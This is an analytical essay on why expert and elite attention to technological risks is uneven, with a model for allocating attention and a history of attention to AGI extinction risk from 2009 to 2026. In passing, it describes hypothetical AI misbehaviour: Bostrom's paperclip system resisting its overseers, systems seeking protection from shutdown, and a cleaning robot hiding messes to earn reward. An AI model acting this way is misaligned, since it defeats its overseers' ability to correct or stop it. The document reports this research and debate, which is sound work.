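# Why important technological risks receive uneven expert and elite attention

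## What counts as attention, and when uneven attention is a mistake

Some technological risks draw large budgets, research fields and hours of legislative time, while others that informed people consider about as important draw very little. Economists, political scientists and sociologists of science have tried to explain the difference. A recent case is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will kill everyone or escape human control, which has moved from the margins of public debate into the US Congress.

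On 30 March 2023 Peter Doocy, a Fox News reporter, asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about an expert's claim that without an indefinite pause in AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die". According to the transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she laughed along with others in the room and remarked on Doocy's delivery. She said that the administration had a "comprehensive process" and took the matter very seriously, then thanked him for the drama and moved on. The next reporter, returning to the subject of an American journalist whom Russia had just detained, apologised for raising "a little more serious topic". In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, the Axios reporter Solender (2026) wrote that by September 2026, after staff of the AI company Anthropic had warned publicly of human extinction, dozens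 of members of Congress from both parties, mostly Democrats, were demanding action, though congressional leaders showed little urgency.

The contrast is slightly weaker than it looks. Doocy was paraphrasing Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose claim was conditional. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quotes him as saying that death was the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current circumstances. The White House was also paying attention to AI. Five days later, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records her announcing a presidential meeting on AI's risks and opportunities. *White House holds news briefing as administration turns attention to AI risks* (Boak, 2023) reports that the Vice President met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May.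 But these efforts concerned rights, privacy, product safety and national security, and very little of the time went to extinction. Whether that was a mistake, or whether the mistake came in 2026, depends on how much time the possibility of extinction deserved.

### The terms and how to measure them

Attention here means the time, staff, money, publication space and agenda time that a group gives to an issue. These are limited, so more for one issue usually means less for another. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, measures attention by annual spending, full-time staff and active supporters. One can also count papers in a research field, and hearings or days of debate in a legislature.

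Such counts depend heavily on which work is included. Little money goes directly to preventing the causes of ageing, for example, but much general biomedical research also helps, and 80,000 Hours thinks that most progress on ageing probably comes from this indirect effort. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI. That is an advocate's figure, and a broader definition of relevant work would raise it too.

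Concern is what people say they believe about a risk, and it can be measured by speeches, signatures on open letters and survey answers. Perceived importance is narrower. It is how large or urgent a group judges a risk to be, and measuring it takes a survey or forecast that asks for a size or a ranking. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, cites examples of both. In a poll of 305 technologists, business and policy leaders and academics, 37% were more concerned than excited about the changes they expected by 2035, which measures concern but not the size of any risk. In a forecasting study, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% to human extinction from AI by 2100, which can be compared with estimates for other risks. Neither figure measures how much of their working time people spend on a risk.

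Experts are people with technical knowledge of the technology in question, which for AI mainly means researchers who publish on machine learning. Elites, some of whom are also experts, are people whose position lets them direct institutions or public debate, such as legislators, ministers, executives, major donors and editors.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people on most intellectual tasks. Usage varies, and 80,000 Hours requires only that the AI compete with people on the most economically valuable cognitive tasks. AGI risk is the possibility that AGI or more capable systems cause human extinction, permanent loss of human control or a comparable catastrophe. This definition follows the conventional picture that *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes, in which a highly advanced system causes one decisive event. However, *AI Research Considerations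 for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that increasingly capable AI could lead to extinction without ever becoming fully general, so counting only attention to AGI risk may miss work on equally severe dangers.

### A simple model of how to divide attention

Suppose one decision-maker has a budget $A$, in money or researcher-years, to divide among several risks. For each risk $i$, let $w_i$ be its importance (how much good it would do to remove the risk entirely), $t_i$ its tractability (how readily the risk yields to effort) and $a_i$ the attention it gets. Suppose also that the good done by working on a risk grows with the logarithm of the attention. The task is then to maximise

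$$\sum_i w_i t_i \ln(a_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_i = A.$$

Because of the logarithm, every doubling of effort adds the same amount, $w_i t_i \ln 2$, so the second million adds far more than the hundredth. 80,000 Hours defines solvability in nearly the same way, as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would solve.

One extra unit of attention to risk $i$ adds $w_i t_i / a_i$. At the best division this quantity must be the same for every risk, because otherwise the decision-maker could do more good by moving a unit from a low-yielding risk to a high-yielding one. Call the common value $\lambda$. Then $a_i = w_i t_i / \lambda$. Since the attention must add up to $A$, it follows that $\lambda = \sum_j w_j t_j / A$, and so

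$$a_i = A \, \frac{w_i t_i}{\sum_j w_j t_j}.$$

Each risk's share of the budget is proportional to its importance times its tractability. If all the risks are equally tractable, attention should be proportional to importance.

For health research, Reiss and Kitcher (2009) call that special case the fair-share principle in *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*. It holds that global resources should be divided among diseases in proportion to the suffering each causes. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) does not follow it strictly. A review from the National Academies discusses public health need as the first of several NIH criteria. In *Burden of Disease and NIH Funding Priorities*, Sally Rockey, writing as an NIH deputy director, wanted measures of need to be considered together with "scientific opportunity", which is roughly tractability. *On the unfairness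 of the fair-share principle for health research* (2025) finds ethical and epistemic problems in strict proportionality even for narrowly biomedical research.

Suppose one risk is ten times as important as another but only a fifth as tractable, so that $w = 10$ and $t = 1$ for the first, and $w = 1$ and $t = 5$ for the second. The products are 10 and 5, so the first risk should get twice the attention of the second, and a budget of 30 units should be split 20 to 10. Someone who looked only at importance would expect a ten-to-one split and might think this one was badly wrong.

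The last column below measures the loss from a wrong split as the share of the budget that the decision-maker could throw away and still do equally well, provided she divided the rest correctly.

| Units to the first risk | Units to the second risk | Equivalent loss of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | none |
| 15 | 15 | 5.5% |
| 27.3 | 2.7 | 20% |
| 1 | 29 | 81% |

In the model, splitting the money evenly, regardless of importance and tractability, loses surprisingly little benefit, while giving almost nothing to the risk that deserved most loses a great deal. So if the model is even roughly right, moderate unevenness in either direction deserves little concern, and the cases worth investigating are those where a risk with a high product of $w$ and $t$ gets almost nothing.

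### What the model leaves out

This argument depends heavily on returns being logarithmic, and the evidence for that is decent but not strong. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas that contain many dissimilar problems. He reasoned that people solve the easiest problems first, and that the resources needed to solve the rest vary by several orders of magnitude. As evidence, he cited new drug approvals in the US, which rose roughly in a straight line while the resources behind them grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. He also said that the law should fail at the very start and very end of a field, and cited a study that found square-root returns in young fields, though it measured progress by counting first-rate contributors, which is an uncertain proxy.

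That matters for a new risk, because under square-root returns the best shares are proportional to the square of $w_i t_i$. The two-to-one split in the example becomes four to one, or 24 units against 6. The 81% in the table also comes from the region near zero, where the logarithm is least reliable.

Some work has no smooth curve. *Against neglectedness* objects that this kind of reasoning cannot handle causes in which progress does little good until everything comes together at the end. If the first risk needed 25 units before anything worked, giving it 20 would waste all 20, and the sensible choices would be to fund it past the threshold or leave it alone. A careful planner could then have considered a risk and dropped it, leaving it with zero attention.

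*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that, among problems people choose to analyse, tractability varies by only two or three orders of magnitude. The 80,000 Hours rubric lets importance vary by eight. If both ranges are right, low tractability can easily justify neglecting a problem that is ten times more important than another, but hardly ever one that is a million times more important. The estimate assumes logarithmic returns, so it doesn't apply to problems where progress depends on reaching a threshold.

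Past work also affects how new spending should be divided. Suppose that earlier generations had already put 18 units of still-useful work into the first risk and none into the second. Adding 30 new units brings the total to 48. The best final division is 32 to 16, so 14 of the new units should go to the first risk and 16 to the second. The less important risk would then receive more of this year's spending without anyone having made a mistake.

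The model also has a single decision-maker, while real attention comes from ministries, companies, universities and foundations with different expertise. A machine learning conference that publishes nothing on nuclear war is not neglecting it. *How Good Is NLP?* (2021), which applies this style of reasoning to research on language technology, works out priorities for a particular researcher or team, and counts both the small effect of joining a crowded field and the other work that the team gives up. The quantity to compare with $w_i t_i$ is the total attention from all institutions. But every institution can use this division of labour to defend its inattention at the same time, each assuming that another is handling the problem.

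The hardest omission is disagreement about $w$ itself, which is very large for AGI risk. In the forecasting study by Karger and colleagues that Mandel reviews, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-range questions, gave 0.38%. The AI experts also disagreed more among themselves than the superforecasters did.

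This eightfold gap need not affect how a budget is divided, because the formula uses only ratios. Both groups rated extinction from AI a little over five times as likely as extinction from nuclear technology (the experts' nuclear figure came from nuclear specialists). If importance is proportional to probability and the two risks are equally tractable, a budget for those two alone should give AI about 84% on the superforecasters' numbers and 85% on the experts'. The gap matters when AI is compared with a present-day problem. If everyone agrees that the problem matters as much as a 1% chance of extinction and is just as tractable as AI risk, AI's share is 28% on the superforecasters' numbers and 75% on the experts'.

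Much of the public argument has this second form, with some saying that AI's existential risks get too little attention and others that they get too much. 80,000 Hours thinks that far fewer people work on AI's gravest risks than the stakes warrant. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) complains that existential risk has taken a "disproportionate mind-share" of the public debate on AI safety, and Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls extinction from a rogue AI extremely unlikely. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their effort on more urgent AI risks for now, but will have to face the existential ones as systems approach general intelligence. Even if they agree on who spent what, someone who holds Noema's view will find the mistake in 2026, and someone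 who holds 80,000 Hours' view will find it in 2023.

### Evidence that would show a mistake

Uneven attention alone therefore doesn't prove a mistake, so a claim of neglect needs further support. In the model, the best division is uneven in nearly every case, and once the model includes past work, thresholds and specialisation, almost any pattern of spending could be right for some values of $w$ and $t$.

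The most useful evidence to add is the group's own estimates of the risk. If the people who control the attention rate a risk as large and tractable but give it almost no attention, a critic can show that they are being inconsistent without first settling how large the risk is. The critic still has to count indirect effort and what other institutions are doing. Even then, the inconsistency doesn't prove that the risk deserves more attention, since the group could be wrong about the risk and right, by luck, to ignore it.

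Whether uneven attention is a mistake also depends on the reasons for it. 80,000 Hours concedes that neglect is a good sign for a newcomer only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons. Many scientists avoid studying the causes of ageing because they think the problem is very hard, which is a respectable reason even if they are wrong. Fear of ridicule would be a bad reason, because it carries no information about $w$ or $t$. In *Facing AI extinction*, the AI researcher David Krueger started from Jean-Pierre's laugh and argued that his colleagues dismissed the danger for reasons that were mainly "cultural and historical". By his account, repeated cycles of hype had led most of them to stop asking what would happen if they succeeded. This is one insider's testimony, and the history he describes is also consistent with a better reason. Researchers may have judged that there was little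 useful work to do without a system remotely like AGI to study.

A small trial can sometimes show which of the two readings is right. If a funder puts a modest amount of money into a neglected risk and good projects appear quickly, low tractability was probably not the reason for the neglect. Poor results are harder to interpret, because progress may require more money than the trial provided.

Changes in attention over time can also help identify mistakes. In the model, a risk's share of attention should change only when someone learns something new about that risk or a competing one: its importance, its tractability, the shape of returns to work on it, or the work already done. If attention jumps without any such new information, either the old level or the new one was wrong, though we can't tell which from the jump alone. AI systems changed a great deal between March 2023 and September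 2026, so a careful planner could have had good reason to give AI more attention in September 2026 than in March 2023.

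## How AI researchers' attention to AGI risk changed, 2009 to 2026

In the 2000s most sustained work on AGI risk happened outside university AI departments. The statistician I. J. Good had set out its central idea in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a smarter one. He called this an intelligence explosion. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) dates the start of the organised effort to 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012. Yudkowsky first meant to build a safe superhuman AI, and the institute turned to studying the dangers only later. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky,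 Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

These groups were tiny. Katja Grace, who later ran surveys of AI researchers, stayed with the Californian group in 2009 and remembers about twenty people living nearby, and more who commented on blogs.

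AI researchers had some reason to ignore the early arguments about AGI risk. Burden and colleagues describe those made before 2000 as pure speculation, unsupported by a formal framework or observations. They think the astronomer Martin Rees was reasonable to place the best-known prophets of an intelligence explosion at or beyond the "visionary fringe". The arguments became more careful in the 2000s, when Yudkowsky and Bostrom began to use decision theory, but they still concerned machines that nobody knew how to build.

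Often, though, people debated who believed in the risk and never got to the arguments. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post from 2015, reports that around 2007 the usual reply was to come back when someone other than internet crackpots believed it. After several famous scientists and businessmen had voiced concern, the reply became that no real experts shared it. Asking who holds a view is sensible for people who can't judge the argument themselves, but AI researchers were the people best placed to judge this one.

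### The 2009 panel

The field's first organised look at AGI risk came in 2008, when Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both became prominent sceptics. According to AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, their task included sorting out the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about where AI might lead.

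In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these questions suggested telling outsiders that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to shift attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on. Panelists also agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could estimate how likely one was.

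The interim report gives no probabilities or votes, and there was some sharp disagreement despite the overall scepticism. David McAllester, a machine learning professor, chaired the group on long-term control. According to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he considered it inevitable that machines would one day design better versions of themselves, thought this could happen within a couple of decades, and called it an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

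The interim report contains little argument beyond the pace of AI progress. The panel met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman chose the place partly for that association but stressed the difference. The biologists had met during a moratorium, soon after learning to modify genetic material, whereas AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing. Progress sped up within a few years, which ought to change a judgement based on its being slow.

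Although the panel thought loss of control unlikely, it led to a lasting forum for discussing AI's effects on society. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the study of that name, a long-running project at Stanford, to the panel.

### Deep learning, *Superintelligence* and the 2015 letter

In 2012 a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto won the leading image recognition competition by a wide margin, and deep learning (training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data) soon became the dominant approach in the field. Before then, Krueger had not expected to see human-level AI in his lifetime.

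Bart Selman of Cornell, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel with Horvitz, described how his colleagues' views had changed in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a conference in January 2015. He recalled that in 2009 the general view was that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside the field seemed alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because of progress in machine perception. For decades, researchers had developed methods of planning, search and reasoning that relied on a description of the machine's surroundings, but nothing could supply one well. Once neural networks began to interpret images and sound, many of these older methods became more useful because they could use the networks' output.

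Selman also mentioned unprecedented commercial investment in the field. He noted that many researchers had abandoned neural networks and that nobody had predicted their success, which would have made the field's forecasts of slow progress look less reliable too.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used the term for an intellect far smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom argued that almost any goal is compatible with a high level of intelligence, so a very capable system need not have humane goals. He also argued that systems with very different goals would have reason to seek the same things as means to those goals, such as resources and protection from being switched off. In his best-known example, a system with the trivial goal of making paperclips turns the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory, and resists its overseers because they might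 reduce the number of paperclips.

It is hard to separate the book's influence from that of the new technology. Burden and colleagues credit both with drawing talent and money into the subject. But Selman, who knew these researchers well, lists only technical and commercial developments as reasons for the change. His list suggests that what researchers saw in their own laboratories influenced them more than philosophical argument did.

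Krueger's *Diary of a Doomer*, a first-person history of the period written in 2026, partly supports this, though he is a committed advocate and describes only the circles he moved in. When he joined the University of Montreal in 2013 to study deep learning, he thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry, might be looking forward to AI replacing people, or might not have considered the matter. He found that most of them hadn't considered it. He recalls that after *Superintelligence* brought the subject into the newspapers, his colleagues did engage with it, mainly to dismiss it, and that virtually everyone he spoke to mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering.

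*Diary of a Doomer* describes a case in which expertise alone wasn't enough to make researchers take the risk seriously. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, began raising the issue at a conference panel in 2013, before Bostrom's book. People in Krueger's part of the field dismissed him as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning. People had asked for real experts, but now they wanted experts in deep learning, and the three most famous, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, all played down the danger. Krueger suspects that they didn't want to consider bad news about a method that had only just begun to work. He offers no evidence about their motives, and they could reasonably have thought at the time that their systems were still very limited.

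Selman had prepared his slides for a meeting in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers included Horvitz, Russell, Selman and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. They admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. The meeting had separate sessions on economics, law, the prospects for human-level AI, and whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". In the session on the intelligence explosion, Selman and Bostrom gave talks, and one of DeepMind's founders sat on a panel with Yudkowsky, who had not taken part when AAAI's panel discussed ideas like his six years earlier.

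Selman told the meeting that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching but had no consensus on what to do. He thought the 1975 model of restricting DNA experiments would work poorly for AI, because those experiments had posed immediate dangers that physical containment could reduce, while the techniques behind a dangerous AI would also be in ordinary products. He thought building safeguards into AI systems was more promising, and pointed out that it offered researchers many interesting problems.

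The open letter that followed took the same approach. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk dated 11 January, counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signers. When AAAI printed the letter in its magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor put the number of signers at nearly 7,000. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed, which impressed one commenter in *Research Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion among members of the older online community. At least eight members of the 2009 panel, including Etzioni, were among the prominent signatories.

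The letter they had signed, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was very mild. It recommends research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and its plainest demand is that the systems "must do what we want them to do". The words "extinction" and "superintelligence" do not appear. The attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), covers the more alarming possibilities, including systems that would resist being shut down or given a new task, alongside many less dramatic subjects.

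A researcher who thought the idea of extinction absurd could therefore consistently sign, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of concern about AGI risk. It is better evidence that researchers had come to accept safety as a proper research subject.

### Safety as a machine learning problem

In June 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned part of that broad subject into specific problems for machine learning. It used the example of a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter, or cover up a mess if it was rewarded for seeing none. Other problems were how to train the robot when people can check only a little of its work, how to let it try new things without causing an accident, and how to make it behave sensibly in a building unlike the one where it learned.

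In both the reward problem and the paperclip story, the machine satisfies the goal as written but defeats its purpose. But a graduate student could study the cleaning robot with existing software and publish a result without taking a position on whether AI would kill everyone. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking such extreme scenarios.

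*Diary of a Doomer* credits this paper, and the first AI safety workshop at a top machine learning conference, with giving the subject some legitimacy in 2016. The mockery mostly stopped. Krueger describes telling strangers at conferences that he worked on preventing AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say "cool" and name their own specialty. If he asked whether the danger worried them, they said they mostly thought about their own research. He felt they were treating him like a cult member whose beliefs they hoped not to hear about. Ng compared worrying about the risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Bengio, who had been one of Krueger's supervisors in Montreal, went from calling the concern nonsense to thinking that a few people should probably work on it, though he considered other problems more pressing.

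The safety researchers had made real progress in getting attention, and could now work and publish on problems they cared about. But most of their colleagues had accepted the work without agreeing with the reason for it.

Grace's recollections agree with Krueger's on timing. She saw the 2015 conference as a sign that more people, and more prominent ones, had become interested in AGI risk, and she recalls interest rising through 2018. She spent those years among people who already worried about AI, though, so she can confirm that interest grew but can say little about how machine learning departments received the subject.

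The preface to *ARCHES*, the 2020 research agenda cited earlier, suggests several reasons why technical research agendas still contained no long, explicit discussion of existential risk from AI. Computer scientists did not customarily discuss in their papers how new technology might do harm. Most relevant work also helped with smaller problems, so authors could present it in more concrete terms. The idea of existential risk from AI had also first become popular as science fiction. *ARCHES* fits Krueger's account very well, but he was one of its two authors, so it is hardly independent confirmation. It is still useful because he and his co-author wrote it before the later events that might have coloured his memory.

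A count of papers that mention extinction would miss any researchers who worked on extinction risk but described their projects as work on robots and vases. Counting all safety papers instead would include many researchers who had never considered extinction.

### The dispute between Etzioni and his critics

In 2016 Etzioni, who by then ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed AAAI fellows to try to show that experts didn't share Bostrom's fears. He asked them when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports 80 responses, a 41% response rate. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

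In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the survey contained no question about a threat. Russell had taken part in it and answered "more than 25 years". They pointed out that one could use the same figures to announce that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They added that Bostrom had asked about outcomes in his survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

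Dafoe and Russell were right about what the survey showed, since a predicted date isn't an estimate of danger. Their own evidence also had weaknesses. "On balance bad" includes many outcomes less severe than extinction, and *AI Researchers On AI Risk* notes of the same research that people who take human-level AI seriously may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

The dispute over surveys was also about whether distant risks deserve attention now. Dafoe and Russell argued that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore catastrophic climate risks more than 25 years away. Etzioni could have answered that people already knew which gases to stop emitting, whereas nobody knew what a superintelligent machine would look like. In the terms of the earlier model, a distant date can make today's work on a risk less tractable without making the risk less important. *Concrete Problems*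 is relevant here because it described work that people could start immediately. Neither side's survey could settle whether solutions found for cleaning robots would still hold for a superintelligence.

In a conciliatory reply on 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and left the remaining differences to be settled over time. Etzioni and Russell had both signed the 2015 letter, so the exchange also shows how little it committed its signers to.

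### Language models and open worry

Large language models changed the position of safety research again by making one of its problems commercially important. Such a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. As Burden and colleagues explain, it can do arithmetic, summarise articles and answer questions, but only with a suitable prompt or further training, because by itself it just continues a text. With GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, companies had a system whose abilities were hard to draw out. Making it reliably do what its user wanted, a problem safety researchers had called alignment for years, became worth a lot of money.

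Krueger recalls that interest in alignment surged from 2020, and that within a few years everybody recognised a problem most of the field had dismissed. By his account, researchers came to see alignment as obviously a problem, though not an existential one. He had expected intellectual curiosity to draw them in much earlier, because the questions seemed to him unusually deep, and he was surprised that it took commercial usefulness.

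If he is right, much of the growth in alignment research is weak evidence of growing concern about AGI risk. A company that considered extinction impossible would still pay for a model that follows instructions. Such work overlaps only partly with safety, and Krueger thought that the popular methods, which train a system on people's judgements of its output, did very little to make it trustworthy.

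By his account, the worry spread in 2021 and more strongly in 2022. Professors who had been in the field at least as long as he had began telling him that they were seriously concerned about human extinction and asking what they should do. He says that not everyone in the field felt this way, but that the sceptics had become discouraged.

Krueger was less positive at the time, still asking in the April 2023 comment cited earlier why more experts weren't weighing in. Hindsight may have made the earlier shift look larger than it was. Both accounts may also be true, if researchers had begun to worry in private but kept quiet in public. Krueger does recall people hinting at the subject to see how others would react. Something similar may have happened before, since *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes Russell as finding that senior colleagues who had never shown any concern were "privately thinking"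 that the field should take the issue very seriously. This evidence comes from people whom worried researchers would naturally approach, so it can't show how common private worry was.

### The 2023 extinction statement

Krueger says he initiated the next step, a public statement on extinction. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published it on 30 May 2023. Its single 22-word sentence calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement should create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously. With common knowledge, each expert knows that others are worried and that everyone else knows it too, so nobody need fear being the first to speak.

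The 2015 letter had avoided the word "extinction", but the 2023 statement was almost entirely about it. The statement left out how extinction might happen, how likely it was, when it might come and what governments should do, so people who disagreed about all of those could still sign it. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers did (Roose, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023). The organisers checked signatures by email or personal contact (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, were listed first. Other signatories included Russell and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard textbook, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

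The most informative signatures came from people who had earlier taken a different position. Hinton and Bengio had both played down the danger in the mid-2010s, and Horvitz had commissioned the 2009 panel and reported its doubts about large-scale loss of control. Their signatures show that the change wasn't only a matter of a younger, more anxious generation replacing an older one. With Hinton and Bengio among the signers, it also became very hard to claim that no real expert in deep learning was concerned. The list doesn't show how typical they were, because the signers were a few hundred volunteers. Surveys are better suited to measuring what most researchers thought. The signatures also can't establish that extinction risk is one of the world's most important problems, though the press release describes the coalition as doing so.

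The press release notes that "leaders from Meta have not signed". LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had signed the 2015 letter but did not sign this one. He argued on Twitter around that time that nobody had a basic design even for an AI as clever as a dog, so it was premature to discuss how to make a superhuman one safe. Ng, who didn't sign either, listed pandemics, climate change and asteroids as existential risks and expected AI to help with them, which he saw as a reason to develop it faster. LeCun's objection was the older one, that powerful AI was far off. Ng's would apply even if powerful AI were close, because in his view slowing AI down could itself lead to deaths.

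Some researchers objected to the wording. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI who knew and respected many of the signatories complained that such a statement was bound to cause alarm, and that they should have specified what they feared. He had a point, because readers can't judge a risk without knowing how the harm would come about. But the vagueness also allowed so many people to sign, since a detailed account of how extinction might happen would probably have divided them.

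### Calls for prohibition, and the remaining sceptics

By 2025 some public demands had gone well beyond research. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2015 letter, released a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. By 2026 the institute listed more than 134,000 signatures. Most of the signers can't be AI researchers, so the total reflects public support much more than opinion in the field. The signers of the 2015 letter had asked researchers to do more work of a certain kind, whereas a prohibition would require some researchers to stop what they were doing.

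Some people remain unconvinced. In *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), Krueger writes that he feels concern is finally going mainstream, but that he has felt this before and been disappointed. He thinks the claim that human-level AI is too far off to worry about has given way to the claim that AI is all hype and that companies promote fear of extinction to make their products sound powerful. He answers that AI safety existed before Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did. Grace's memories of 2009 support this and rule out the idea that the companies invented the worry, but they don't show whether companies now find it useful or whether the systems are as capable as their makers claim.

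Etzioni took a more testable position some years after his dispute with Dafoe and Russell. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on an online forum, he proposed looking for early signs that AGI was near. His signs were fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, machines that formulate their own learning problems, and success at limited versions of the Turing test, such as working out what a pronoun refers to when the grammar alone leaves it unclear.

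Selman had used a puzzle of that last kind in Puerto Rico, and credited it to Etzioni. The machine is told that a large ball crashed right through a table because it was made of Styrofoam, and must say whether "it" means the ball or the table. In January 2015 Selman listed such common sense among the field's important unknowns. Language models now solve puzzles like this routinely, so at least one of the warning signs Etzioni called canaries has appeared. A sceptic can fairly reply that the puzzle was easier than it looked, and that a machine may solve it without the understanding it was supposed to test.

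## How political, business and media elites' attention to AGI risk changed, 2014 to August 2026

Some famous people were warning the public about AGI risk before most AI researchers would discuss it. In 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat and compared building it to "summoning the demon". That December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote in January 2015 that he agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people weren't concerned. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, then become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later.

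David Atkins, a writer and elected member of the Democratic National Committee, wrote in Washington Monthly in February 2015 that most people who worked on policy rolled their eyes at the warnings. He said religious conservatives didn't believe that people could create humanlike intelligence, and fiscal conservatives cared more about the current quarter's earnings than about projections for 20 or 30 years ahead. Liberals doubted that a scientific breakthrough could reorganise society, and preferred to blame the wealthy for middle-class workers' troubles. In his view, climate change at least suited the left politically, but transformational AI suited neither party, so both dismissed it as a crackpot concern.

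Atkins cites no interviews or surveys, so his account is an insider's impression, and some of the eye-rolling he describes was about unemployment, not extinction. His claim that scientists were "shouting from the rooftops" while nobody in serious policy circles heard them is less convincing, because the three people he named were a physicist and two businessmen. In Krueger's account of the same period, deep learning researchers mostly mocked the idea. A congressional aide who called one of these researchers in early 2015 would probably have been told there was nothing to worry about. It is therefore not clear that policy circles were indifferent because they failed to listen to experts.

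### What officials wrote in 2016 and 2021

In June 2016 the White House held a public workshop on AI safety and control, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US government departments, published the findings that October in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

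The Council gave AGI risk about one page in a report of more than forty pages. It explained the idea of an intelligence explosion and described a "dystopian vision" in which people would be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It noted that some influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to these fears, but concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

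The Council gave two reasons. First, it agreed with private-sector experts that AI with general human abilities was at least decades away, although it noted that expert forecasts ranged from 2030 to centuries ahead. Second, it argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said officials should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed, and fund research on longer-term capabilities.

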